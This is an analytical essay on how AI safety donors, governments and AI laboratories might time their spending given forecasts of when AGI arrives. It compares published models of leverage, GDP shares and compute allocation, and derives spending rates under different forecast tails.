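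The formulas are still useful for finding how probable the early scenario must be to get priority. With the other medians fixed, the direct formula favours preparing for early AI when that probability is above about 6%, and the growth formula does so above 25%. The median estimate in 2015 was about 18%, so only the direct formula favoured early AI. Kokotajlo's forecast puts well over half the probability before 2035, so both formulas would now favour the early scenario, unless the other ratios have changed a lot. The harder choice today is between dates that Cotton-Barratt would have counted as early.

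### 2027, 2035 or 2045

MacAskill and Mia Taylor's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026), which they call a rough research note, compares scenarios in which AI systems fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They estimate the leverage of each scenario but not its probability.

Let P be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and K the value of the future if there is no takeover, on a scale where 0 is a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. Some piece of work changes these from P and K to P′ and K′. Its value is

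(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)

The first term is the gain from making a takeover less likely. It depends on K because preventing a takeover in 2027 is worth less if the surviving world is likely to end up under a dictator anyway. The second term is the gain from improving the future that follows.

To estimate K, MacAskill and Taylor each guessed the chance of avoiding each of four other failures. Each chance in the table assumes the world has avoided a takeover and the failures in the rows above.

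| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Power going to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure to reflect well or to compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
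| **K, as published** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

"Extreme concentration" here means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Taylor's 76% for 2027 assumes an 85% chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, and a 22% risk of a coup if it does. It also assumes a 10% chance that China gains the advantage, and a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it does. Together these give a 24% risk of extreme concentration, which leaves 76%. By 2035 a slower transition reduces the American coup risk to 10%, but China's chance of gaining the advantage rises to 30%. By 2045 China's chance is 50%, which is the main reason the value of the future falls again.

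Taylor and MacAskill therefore both rate a future without a takeover highest if AGI arrives in 2035. Someone should prepare for 2027 over 2035 only if they can reduce takeover risk by 29% more in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's values (0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29), or 54% more on MacAskill's (0.068 / 0.044 = 1.54). This means removing about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points of risk in 2027 for each point they could remove in 2035. Preferring 2045 over 2035 requires 58% more on MacAskill's published values and 93% more on Taylor's. The 93% appears to be an error, because Taylor's four chances for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which lowers it to 75%.

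K is higher for 2035 than for 2027 almost entirely because of the least certain guesses. Together, the rows on concentration of power and other catastrophes raise K by only 4% to 6% between the two dates. The rows on values and reflection raise it by 25% for Taylor and 47% for MacAskill. Taylor calls those numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt particularly unsure about the last row. They write that on a different day they might have rated 2027 highest, and that their main point is that K belongs in the calculation.

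### Researchers and funders

For work on preventing takeover, Forethought advises that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start today prepare for early arrival dates, and that funders prepare for dates near 2035. For work on improving the future after takeover has been avoided, it tentatively recommends preparing for dates around 2045, because takeover is more likely to be avoided if AGI arrives later.

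If AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027, the risk of takeover is high and few people are working on it, so one well-placed person can make a large difference. Money is less useful, because nobody can build organisations and train staff fast enough to spend tens of billions of dollars well. If it happens near 2035, projects have time to grow, and a slower transition would leave more time to pay for AI systems to do safety research. MacAskill and Taylor do not quantify any of this, so their advice leaves out what matters most to funders, which is how useful their money would be under each date.

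Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, gives further reasons on each side. If AI will probably turn out fine, most of the remaining danger comes from AGI arriving unusually early, which favours preparing for early dates. If disaster is likely, the few good outcomes may mostly be those where AGI arrives late, which favours preparing for late dates. He thinks the reasons for early dates are slightly stronger, and suggests preparing for the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. On Kokotajlo's forecast, that date is early 2029.

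### Putting the probabilities back in

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, multiplies leverage by probability, but uses the dates when people will make the most important decisions about AI instead of the date when AGI arrives. The post takes the shares of importance from a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The leverage figures adapt answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey from 2024, and tlevin allows that they may be totally wrong.

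| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The post applies the weights to a two-year master's degree that makes a policy worker 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. On importance alone, the degree scores 63 (1.4 × 45) and starting work immediately scores 60. After weighting, the degree scores 61 and starting immediately scores 87. A funder choosing between training programmes and direct work faces a similar calculation.

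Funders can use the same multiplication to test Forethought's advice. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance of full automation of AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. A funder could count only arrivals by September 2028 as the 2027 scenario, which would give 25% to 2027, 45% to 2035 and 30% to 2045. Or it could count everything up to March 2031 as the 2027 scenario, which would give 50% to 2027, 30% to 2035 and 20% to 2045. The table shows how much risk reduction a funder has to buy in the 2035 scenario, relative to the 2027 scenario, for 2035 to be the better target.

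| Chance of 2027, 2035 and 2045 | Taylor's values | MacAskill's values |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 45%, 30% | 0.4 times | 0.4 times |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |

So one forecast gives thresholds that differ threefold, depending on how the funder sorts the years between 2028 and 2031.

Whether money passes the threshold depends on diminishing returns and on other donors. With η = 0.3 and a 7% return, a fund spent over the nine years from 2027 to 2035 produces about five times as much progress as the same fund spent in 2027 alone. But if yearly AI safety grants from all donors stay at the roughly $1.85 billion expected for 2026, the total from 2025 to 2035 will be about 4.5 times the total to the end of 2027. By Cotton-Barratt's direct formula, each unit of progress is then worth 4.5 times less, so the fund reduces risk only about 1.1 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027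 one. That ratio is well above the threshold in the upper row and close to it in the lower one. If grants grow by 25% a year after 2026, the ratio falls to 0.4, and preparing for 2035 is at best as good as preparing for 2027. The advice to funders holds only if other money grows slowly or AI labour makes later spending much more productive.

The advice to researchers holds up better. Someone deciding what to do next year can't get the fivefold gain from spreading the work out, so they keep the full advantage of working on a neglected problem. Under the same assumptions, with flat grants and Taylor's values, the upper row makes a year spent preparing for arrival in 2027 worth about twice as much as a year spent preparing for 2035. In the lower row it is worth nearly six times as much.

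### What the method leaves out

If 2027 passes without AGI, a funder can still use its unspent money and most of the research it bought that year. Multiplying probability by leverage to find one best date leaves this out, because it treats the funder as if it had to give its whole fund to one scenario. Cook and Corlouer's model tracks both the money and the research, along with the falling value of each extra dollar within a year.

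A small example shows how much this matters. It uses the chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, Taylor's values (with 0.16 for 2045), η = 0.3 and a 7% return, and it assumes that progress lasts and spending starts in January 2027. In one version, a unit of progress has the same effect on takeover risk in all three scenarios. In the other, leverage is 3, 1 and 1/3, as in tlevin's post. The last two columns give the benefit as a share of the best schedule's benefit.

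| Plan | Share of the fund spent in 2027 | Equal leverage | Leverage 3, 1, 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan if AGI were sure to come in 2027 | 100% | 30% | 58% |
| Best plan if AGI were sure to come in 2035 | 10% | 87% | 89% |
| Best plan if AGI were sure to come in 2045 | 4% | 91% | 76% |
| Best schedule | 18% (equal leverage) or 46% | 100% | 100% |

A plan for 2035 also spends something in each earlier year, so it still does some good if AGI comes in 2027. A plan for 2027 spends everything in one year, when returns diminish steeply. The funder therefore loses only about a tenth of the benefit by preparing for 2035, even when 2027 is the more likely date and has three times the leverage. This is a better argument for Forethought's advice than the value of the future in 2035. The date is still a poor guide to this year's budget, because the plan for 2035 spends 10% in 2027 and the best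 schedule spends 18% or 46%.

The return on savings may also differ between scenarios. Forethought points out that shares in today's leading AI companies are worth most if AGI comes soon, while a longer wait leaves more time for a crash or for rivals to overtake them. A funder holding such shares would therefore have the most money when there was the least time to spend it. Using a single growth rate, as in the example above, overstates how useful savings in AI shares would be if AGI came late.

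## Models in which a society or an AI laboratory does the spending

A donor's fund shrinks with every grant, but a country or an AI laboratory doesn't have to make a fixed fund last. A country receives new income each year, and a laboratory that lends its chips to safety research has them back the next day. A country that spends on safety gives up consumption, and a laboratory gives up sales to customers or progress towards stronger models.

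### A share of national income

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked what share of GDP a society should spend on lowering the chance that AI kills everyone. His benchmark was Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people at risk and led the United States to give up nearly 4% of GDP in response. Many experts estimate that the risk from AI is at least that high.

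In his model the danger comes once, after T years. Until then people spend the same share s of their income on prevention every year and consume the rest. If they survive, they live out their normal lives. The chance of extinction is

p × [(1 − f) + f × (1 − a)^(s × T)]

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without prevention, p | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending can remove, f | 50% | 0 to 100% |
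| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP removes, a | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a person's remaining life | $10 million, or 180 years of consumption | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger comes, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

At the best share, the last dollar does as much good in prevention as in consumption. Jones writes this condition as

s / (1 − s) = E × remaining risk × L

E is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and L is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. L starts at 180 and falls to about 122 because people will have used up ten of their remaining forty years and Jones discounts by 1% a year. It falls again to about 103 because each dollar is worth more to people who consume less. At the baseline, E is 0.275 and the remaining risk is 0.67%, so the right side is 0.19 and the best share is 15.8% of GDP a year.

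| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
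| Future people, as numerous as those alive today, also count | 29.5% |

When prevention is very effective, the best share is lower because less money is needed. In 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges above, the best share averages 8.1%, and it is zero in a third of them. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number is.

The baseline answer fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a life at 122 years of income, so that reduction is worth about 0.4 years of income, and the programme costs about four times as much. The model appears to measure the value of life in years of income but to count a decade of lower consumption as if it lasted one year.

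The next table repeats the calculation with the cost counted in every year.

| | Danger after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's result, 1% risk | 16.9% | 15.8% | 10.2% |
| Cost counted every year, 1% risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost counted every year, 10% risk | 28% | 16% | 6% |

With a ten-year wait, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%, and a 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so someone who accepts those answers can still defend large spending. His claim that a 1% risk is enough does not hold on the baseline inputs if only the lives of people alive today count.

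The results in which the best spending is zero also depend on the shape of Jones's curve, where the first billion dollars reduces risk hardly more than the hundredth. Spending 1% of American GDP, roughly $290 billion, for one year would lower a 1% risk by only 0.0035 percentage points. With a returns exponent of 0.3, as in the donor models, the first dollars would reduce risk far more than later ones, and some spending would always be worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Their argument is most convincing for cheap measures that nobody has funded yet.

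Counting the cost properly also makes the timing matter more. Halving the wait from ten years to five nearly doubles the best yearly share at a 10% risk, but barely changes it in Jones's version.

### Safety research inside a laboratory

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies how an AI laboratory should divide its computing power, or compute. It models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The laboratory normally gives 50% of its compute to capability research (building stronger models), 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

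A regulator wants the lowest chance of catastrophe, which Gan defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI. In the main case, customers may lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff period, and no new level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The danger in any month is

(danger without protection) × e^(−knowledge)

Without protection, danger builds up every month that a model of a given capability exists, and each step to a stronger model adds more. Safety research increases knowledge, and an extra 0.69 units of knowledge halves all later danger. At the normal 5% safety share of compute, the laboratory gains 0.086 units a month and needs about eight months to halve the danger. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so tripling the share to about 15% speeds up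 learning by only 36%.

In Gan's model, learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount. If the regulator moves one percentage point of compute from customers to safety research for a month, the laboratory gains the same knowledge whichever month it is. The benefit and the cost, however, depend on the month. These results follow from Gan's equations for the full-speed path, with the customers' share held constant.

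| Month | Danger still to come | Loss to customers, compared with month 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 6 | 97% | 1.6 |
| 12 | 89% | 2.7 |
| 15 | 76% | 4.0 |
| 17 | 48% | 6.1 |

Knowledge gained at the start reduces the danger in every later month, but by month 17 half of the danger has already passed. Early safety research also takes less from customers, because a percentage point of compute in month 12 is four times as many chips as in month 0, and those chips run better models. For most of the period, this growing loss to customers is the stronger reason to start early, because about three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months and research done before then can still reduce it.

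Every plan in the next table except the first costs customers the same. Gan first assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, then repeats the calculation with 25%.

| Safety share of compute | Chance of catastrophe, starting from 75% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% | 16% |
| 25.8% for about 12 months, then 5% | 52% | 14% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51% | 14% |

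The laboratory gets almost all the benefit of good timing by changing the share once.

A laboratory can take compute for safety from capability research instead of from customers. This gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also delays better models and the compute that customers would receive once development is finished. In the main case, taking compute from customers sacrifices less if they can use more than 63.5% of the compute after the takeoff period. Taking it from capability research sacrifices less if that research initially uses more than 64% of compute. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. This suggests slowing capability research, but the figure includes free users, so the research share could be below 64%.

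### Where the 75% comes from

Gan takes the main risk figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. *How to pace the US frontier* gives an 18-month takeoff, a 75% risk at full speed and a risk of about 40% under strict safety rules "for the sake of example", and describes both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment as highly uncertain. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve the 40%, which determines how productive safety research is in the model. Under this assumption, the best plan leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe. That chance rises to 58% if the pause would lower the risk only to 50%, and falls to 43% if the pause would lower it to 30%.

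The fall from 75% to 51% therefore results from assumed judgments and is not evidence about what safety research can do. Gan acknowledges in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The proportional effect is steadier than the percentages, since the best plan removes a little under half of the danger added up over the whole period whether the starting figure is 75% or 25%.

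The advice to start early is also open to question, because Gan assumes that stronger models make capability research ten times as fast by the end of the period but do not help safety research at all. In the model, growth in total compute speeds up capability research but not safety research. Making safety research more productive is not enough by itself to reverse the result. On the full-speed path, safety research would have to become about 16 times as productive before the best safety share rose at any point relative to the customers' share.

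Treating safety research exactly like capability research does reverse it. If safety research, like capability research, becomes ten times as productive and benefits from growing compute, Gan's formula implies that its share should rise relative to the customers' share until about month 15. The AI Futures Project similarly wants most of the slowdown to come late, partly because smarter AI could then help with alignment.

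### Does a higher risk of extinction weaken prevention?

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that acknowledging the risk of extinction makes people less willing to prevent it. They suppose that an individual dies with probability m each year and that humanity ends with probability M. A selfish person values enjoyment t years from now at

(1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t

of its value today. Parents who care about their children as much as themselves can ignore m if births replace deaths, because somebody in the family will still be there to enjoy the future. They cannot ignore M, because extinction takes the children too. In a population of constant size, such a family discounts the future at exactly the rate M.

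If people raise their estimate of M from 1% to 9% a year, the value they place on a benefit 20 years away falls from 82% to 15% of the value of the same benefit today. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people will become more impatient and invest less in the long term, including in preventing extinction. They allow an exception if people believe a particular measure will lower the risk. This exception covers a great deal of prevention spending, since anyone who pays for prevention presumably expects it to work.

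The paper derives discount rates but does not calculate how much prevention is worth. A short calculation shows when the argument holds. If every year of human survival has the same value, and people also discount by 1% a year for other reasons, the future is worth 1 / (M + 1%) years.

| Yearly risk of extinction, M | Value of the future | Gain from cutting M by a tenth for ever | Gain from ending the risk |
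|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 years | 2.6 years | 50 years |
| 9% | 10 years | 1.0 year | 90 years |

Growiec and Prettner are right about small cuts in a permanent danger, which are worth less when the danger is high because humanity would soon die out anyway. But ending the danger is worth more when it is high, because a long future then depends on it. Jones assumes that the danger comes only once, so removing a given percentage of the risk is worth more when the risk is larger. In his results, doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises the best share to spend from 15.8% to 23.2%.

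Most AI safety donors, like Jones, think of AGI as a danger that people have to get through once. In the patient-funder rule, the yearly chance of AGI also raises the discount rate, as M does, yet it makes the donor spend faster. This is because a donor whose money is reserved for AI safety can only choose when to spend it on prevention, so impatience makes the donor spend sooner. An impatient society can instead enjoy its income today and not pay for prevention.

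### What a donor can use

Gan's point about early knowledge also applies to donors who spend before the takeoff begins. If donors had already paid for safety knowledge equal to eight months of the laboratory's normal research, that knowledge would halve the danger in every month of the takeoff. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 50% without any change inside the laboratory, which is about the same reduction as Gan's best plan achieves. Like Gan's main case, this figure assumes that the knowledge still works on much stronger models.

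Diminishing returns also matter for donors. Gan's regulator spreads the extra safety research beyond the first month, because quadrupling the safety share only doubles the learning that depends on it. A donor with an exponent of 0.3 faces faster diminishing returns and so has even more reason to spread spending out.

A society's spending shares do not apply to a donor with a fixed pot, because a society receives new income each year while the donor has less left after every grant. If the danger is known to be five years away instead of ten, a donor who ignores interest and divides the pot evenly doubles yearly spending from 10% to 20% of the original sum and spends the same total. A society facing a 10% risk raises its yearly share from 16% to 28% of income, but its total spending falls from about 1.6 years of income to 1.4, because five years of income will now come too late.

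A laboratory cannot store an unused hour of computing and earn interest on it, so Gan's model leaves out interest, one of a donor's main reasons to wait. Neither Gan nor Jones includes uncertainty about when the danger will come. A donor who gives from a salary is closer to Jones's society than to a foundation, and for that donor the share of income to give and the rate at which to spend any savings are separate decisions.

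## How much the advice depends on the median and how much on the tails

Jones and Gan fixed the date of the danger in advance. A donor has only a forecast, usually given as a single median year. In every donor model, changing that year changes the spending rate. The constant-hazard row below uses a 7% return, η = 0.3 and a discount rate d of 3%, as does every calculation in this section unless the text gives other values.

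| Model | Median 8–10 years away | 18 years away | 28–30 years away | 100 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-hazard rule | 13.7% | 6.8% | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* | 5% | | 3% at the peak | nothing for 50 years, then 1% |
| Cook and Corlouer, easy | 25% | 18% | 15% | |
| The same, medium | 30% | 12% | 10% | |
| The same, hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% | |
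| Their alternate model, direct work only | 5–10% | up to 3% | up to 3% | |

In every model, the best spending rate is higher when the median is nearer, but the rates differ between models by a factor of up to seven. The constant-hazard rule shows why, in most models, the rate changes more when the median moves from 18 years away to 8 than when it moves from 28 to 18. With these inputs, the rule sets the rate at 1.3% plus 99% divided by the median wait in years. Adding a year to the median therefore lowers the rate by five percentage points when the median is four years away, but by only 0.2 points when it is twenty years away.

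The table doesn't isolate the effect of the median, because the forecasts also differ in their tails. In Cook and Corlouer's main model, the forecast with a 2030 median gives a 4% chance of AGI after 2050, and the one with a 2040 median gives 35%. Some of the fall in spending from 30% to 12% a year may come from this larger chance of a late AGI rather than from the later median.

One donor model changes the tails while keeping the median fixed. Dickens ran his 2026 averaging rule on a log-normal forecast and a Pareto forecast, both with a median of seven years. The Pareto forecast has a fatter far tail. It rules out AGI in the first three years and puts about a 10% probability on AGI being more than 50 years away. Under both forecasts, spending starts at around 20% of starting wealth a year, but it then falls faster under the Pareto forecast.

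That 10% has almost no influence on what he gives now. If AGI comes in year 50, the averaging rule has him give a fiftieth of the money each year, so everything beyond year 50 adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the first year's share. Calculated exactly, the Pareto forecast gives 15% in the first year, and the model's yearly steps and fixed final year probably account for the rest. Because the rule leaves out investment returns, saving money for a distant date brings no gain, so a fat far tail slows spending much less than it otherwise would.

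### A rule for any forecast

Ramsey's condition, that a dollar should do the same amount of good whenever it is spent, holds for any forecast of when AGI will arrive if research keeps its value and each unit of progress adds the same amount to the chance of success.

Research done at time t helps only if AGI comes later than t, so S(t) takes the place of the term e^(−ht) in the derivation of the constant-hazard rule. Today's dollar, spent at time t, is then worth

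S(t) × e^((r − d)t) × η × x(t)^(η − 1)

This has to be equal at all dates, so x(t)^(1 − η) must rise and fall with S(t) × e^((r − d)t). That gives

spending at time t is proportional to [S(t) × e^((r − d)t)]^(1 / (1 − η))

The date enters only through S(t), the probability that AGI has not come yet. Spending grows in any year when the hazard is below r − d, here 4%, and shrinks when the hazard is above it. The plan must also use up exactly the fund, which fixes the starting rate:

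starting rate = 1 / ∫ from 0 to ∞ of S(t)^(1 / (1 − η)) × e^(−kt) dt, where k = (d − ηr) / (1 − η)

With a constant hazard, the formula turns back into the patient-funder rule.

The formula discounts each dollar only until the funder spends it. That is right if d stands for dangers to the money, such as theft or managers who drop the fund's aims. Cook and Corlouer instead discount success up to the date of AGI, because another catastrophe could come after the research but before AGI. Their version replaces S(t) × e^(−dt) with the integral of p(T) × e^(−dT) over all dates T after t, where p is the probability density of arrival. If the hazard is constant, the two versions give the same schedule. Otherwise, theirs gives the far tail less weight.

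Work that goes stale quickly needs another formula. A company contact who will be gone next year is useful only if AGI comes almost at once, so the density at t takes the place of the survival probability:

spending at time t is proportional to [p(t) × e^((r − d)t)]^(1 / (1 − η))

Both formulas assume that money is useless after AGI. If MacAskill is right that it will still be useful during the intelligence explosion, S(t) must be redefined as the probability that money can still help, which falls more slowly. This has a similar effect to a fatter far tail.

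### One median, seven forecasts

The rates that follow are for a funder whose median date for AGI is seven years away. They are calculated from the two formulas and are not given in any published model.

A constant hazard of 9.9% a year, which puts the median seven years away, gives a starting spending rate of 15.4%. If instead there is a 20% chance that AGI is centuries away, and the remaining 80% follows a constant hazard that keeps the overall median at seven years, the starting rate falls to 7.8%. Under a constant hazard alone, the median would have to rise from seven years to fifteen to produce the same fall, and a median of 24 years gives 5.4%.

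The funder spends so slowly because money saved in case AGI comes late has a long time to grow. About a third of today's fund is set aside to be spent more than 50 years from now, if AGI hasn't come by then.

The advice depends heavily on whether "not for centuries" really means "never". AGI safety research does no good in a world that never gets AGI, so a funder who cares only about AGI should ignore that 20%. In the remaining 80%, AGI is expected sooner than under the plain constant hazard, since 50 of the 80 points fall within seven years, and the starting rate rises to 21.3%. The same 20 points of probability can therefore halve the rate if they mean "not for centuries" or raise it by more than a third if they mean "never". A funder needs to know which of the two a forecaster means by "2033, but maybe never".

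The table adds forecasts that differ in the near tail.

| Forecast, median seven years away | Chance of AGI within a year | Chance that AGI takes over 50 years or never comes | Starting rate, lasting work | Starting rate, work that fades at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 9% | 1% | 15% | 15% |
| No chance for three years, then a high hazard until year 7 | 0 | 1% | 13% | 0 until year 3 |
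| 25% in the first year, then a lower hazard until year 7 | 25% | 1% | 17% | 60% |
| Narrow log-normal: 25% within 4 years | 1% | 1% | 15% | 0, then rising |
| Wide log-normal: 75% within 20 years | 11% | 10% | 12% | 0, then rising within months |
| 20% centuries away, the rest at a constant hazard | 10% | 20% | 8% | 21% |
| 20% never, the rest at a constant hazard | 10% | 20% | 21% | 21% |

The first three forecasts are identical after year seven, so they differ only in the near tail. For lasting work, moving from a forecast with no chance of AGI in the next three years to one with a 25% chance within one year raises the starting rate by less than four points. Even under the second forecast, money kept for a year has a 75% chance of still being useful, and research bought today will help whether AGI comes in year two or year twenty.

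For work that fades at once, the advice depends almost entirely on the near tail. The same change raises the starting rate from zero to 60%. The far tail has no effect, because work that is worthless by next year can't help prepare for the next century. Real work fades at a rate between those in the two columns. A funder paying for research, which fades slowly, should therefore worry most about the far tail, and one paying for lobbying or for tests of current models should worry most about the next two or three years.

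### How doubt between two forecasts becomes a far tail

A forecast's far tail comes more often from doubt about which of two views is right than from a separate belief in a 20% chance of AGI centuries from now. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, mixed a short forecast (median 2027) with the Metaculus forecast at the time (median 2039). The first four columns of the table give his figures. The last column comes from applying the formula for lasting work to a constant hazard with the same median as each forecast, five or 17 years away.

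| Weight on the short forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 | 21% |
| 75% | 2025 | 2028 | 2034 | 15% |
| 50% | 2026 | 2030 | 2041 | 11% |
| 25% | 2027 | 2033 | 2051 | 9% |
| 0 | 2030 | 2039 | 2060 | 7% |

Giving the slower forecast a weight of one quarter moves the median by only one year but lowers the starting spending rate from 21% to 15%. An even mixture lowers it to 11%, below the 14% midpoint between the rates for each forecast alone, because the slower forecast gives a higher chance that AGI has still not arrived once saved money has grown.

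So forecasts with the same median of 2030 can go with quite different spending plans. The forecast in Cook and Corlouer's main model reaches a 75% probability of AGI by about 2035, and Cook's even mixture reaches it by 2041.

### Why a log-normal forecast can leave no best plan

The patient-funder rule had no solution when waiting always looked better. With a log-normal forecast, this happens whatever the median is if d is below ηr (2.1% here).

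Postponing spending by a year gains ηr and loses d plus that year's hazard. Under a constant hazard the loss stays high, but under a log-normal forecast the hazard eventually falls towards zero. In the wide log-normal from the table, it is 2.2% a year after 50 years without AGI and 1.4% after 100. If d is 1%, the gain exceeds the loss in every year from about year 130. The amount worth saving for those later years then has no upper limit, and the best initial spending rate falls to zero.

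This affects the published models, which use log-normal forecasts. With Cook and Corlouer's long-run inputs, ηr is 2.55% for research, above their discount rate, so the simple formula would give no best plan. Their model still produces one because its success curve flattens at the top and the model ends in 2100.

Setting an end date is the weakest of these fixes, because the spending rate can then depend heavily on the date chosen. With the wide log-normal and d = 1%, the starting rate is 7.4% if the plan ends after 75 years, 4.9% after 200 and about 1% after 500. With d = 3%, the end date hardly matters and the rate stays close to 12%. A discount rate above ηr solves the problem mathematically, but the funder needs a reason to discount that much, such as a 3% yearly risk that the fund loses its purpose. The flattening success curve is the soundest fix. It also means that a funder should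 not set aside large sums for the 2200s based on the simple formula, even if the forecast has a fat tail.

### Why a log-normal forecast can miss the next few years

A log-normal curve also starts at zero, whatever its median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and 50% by the end of 2033. Those dates are four and seven years from the start of 2027, so this is the narrow log-normal in the table. It implies a chance of just under 1% in 2027 and 7% by the end of 2028. A constant hazard with the same median implies 9% and 18%.

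For lasting work the choice of forecast makes little difference, since both give a starting spending rate of about 15%. If the work loses its value at once, the funder would spend less than 1% of the fund in the first year under the log-normal and about 14% under the constant hazard. The lower figure comes from the shape of the log-normal curve, and nothing the forecaster said supports it over the higher one.

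Widening a log-normal curve doesn't make it fit Kokotajlo's forecast, which Ord reproduces. The forecast has a median four years away, with 10% of the probability in the first year and 10% beyond 25 years. A log-normal has only two parameters, and this forecast needs at least three. If the curve matches the median and the first year, it puts only about 5% beyond 25 years. If it matches the median and the far tail, it puts 17% in the first year.

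The formula works with any list of probabilities, so the curve isn't needed. Entering Kokotajlo's figures for each presidential term gives a starting rate of 18% for lasting work if AGI keeps arriving at the same pace after year 25. The rate is 14% if the last tenth of the probability is centuries away, and 24% if that tenth is the chance that AGI never arrives. A constant hazard with a four-year median gives 26%. The best starting rate under his forecast is therefore lower than its median suggests, and assumptions about the last tenth can change the rate by ten points.

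### Spending on the less likely dates

If the success curve is S-shaped, a funder may want to prepare mainly for AGI dates it considers unlikely. Cook and Corlouer call this a wager. For example, a funder wagers on a long wait if it thinks AGI will probably come soon, but believes nothing can be done in that case and so decides its money should go toward preparing for a later date.

The model only occasionally recommends saving for that reason. In the example where it does, the median AGI date is 2030, but the chance of success is only 0.1% today. That chance rises fairly steeply once the field has made enough progress, and it takes about 69 more units of preparedness to reach 50%. The example also needs a low discount rate (0.5%) and research that can largely replace influence. If influence mattered more and kept getting more expensive, the funder would need to buy it sooner.

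The opposite wager is to spend fast even though the median is far away. In Cook and Corlouer's example, the median is 2050, the difficulty is medium, and research is a poor substitute for influence. The funder then has to buy influence while it is cheap, or while it will still last until an early AGI. Cook and Corlouer wanted more work on this wager because a funder can make it only now.

The two wagers fit the pattern in the table of seven-year forecasts. The far tail, where AGI comes late, matters more when research is long-lasting and still needs a lot of money, and the near tail matters more when influence fades quickly.

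### Which forecast to use in 2026

Forecasters use "AGI" to mean different events. In a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. The table converts several median forecasts into spending rates, assuming a constant hazard and counting from the start of 2027 to the end of the median year.

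| Forecast | What has to happen | Median | Starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI matches or beats the best experts at nearly all mental work | 2030 | 26% |
| Metaculus, in 2025 | AI passes set tests, some of them with robots | about 2030 | 26% |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | 6.5% |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | 6% |
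| The same survey | Full automation of labour, including its use in the economy | 2116 | 2.4% |

The last two rows come from the same survey, but their rates differ by a factor of two and a half depending on which question was asked. Sarma and colleagues add that wording alone can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. Moving the 2047 median that much earlier would raise the rate from 6% to between 10% and 18%.

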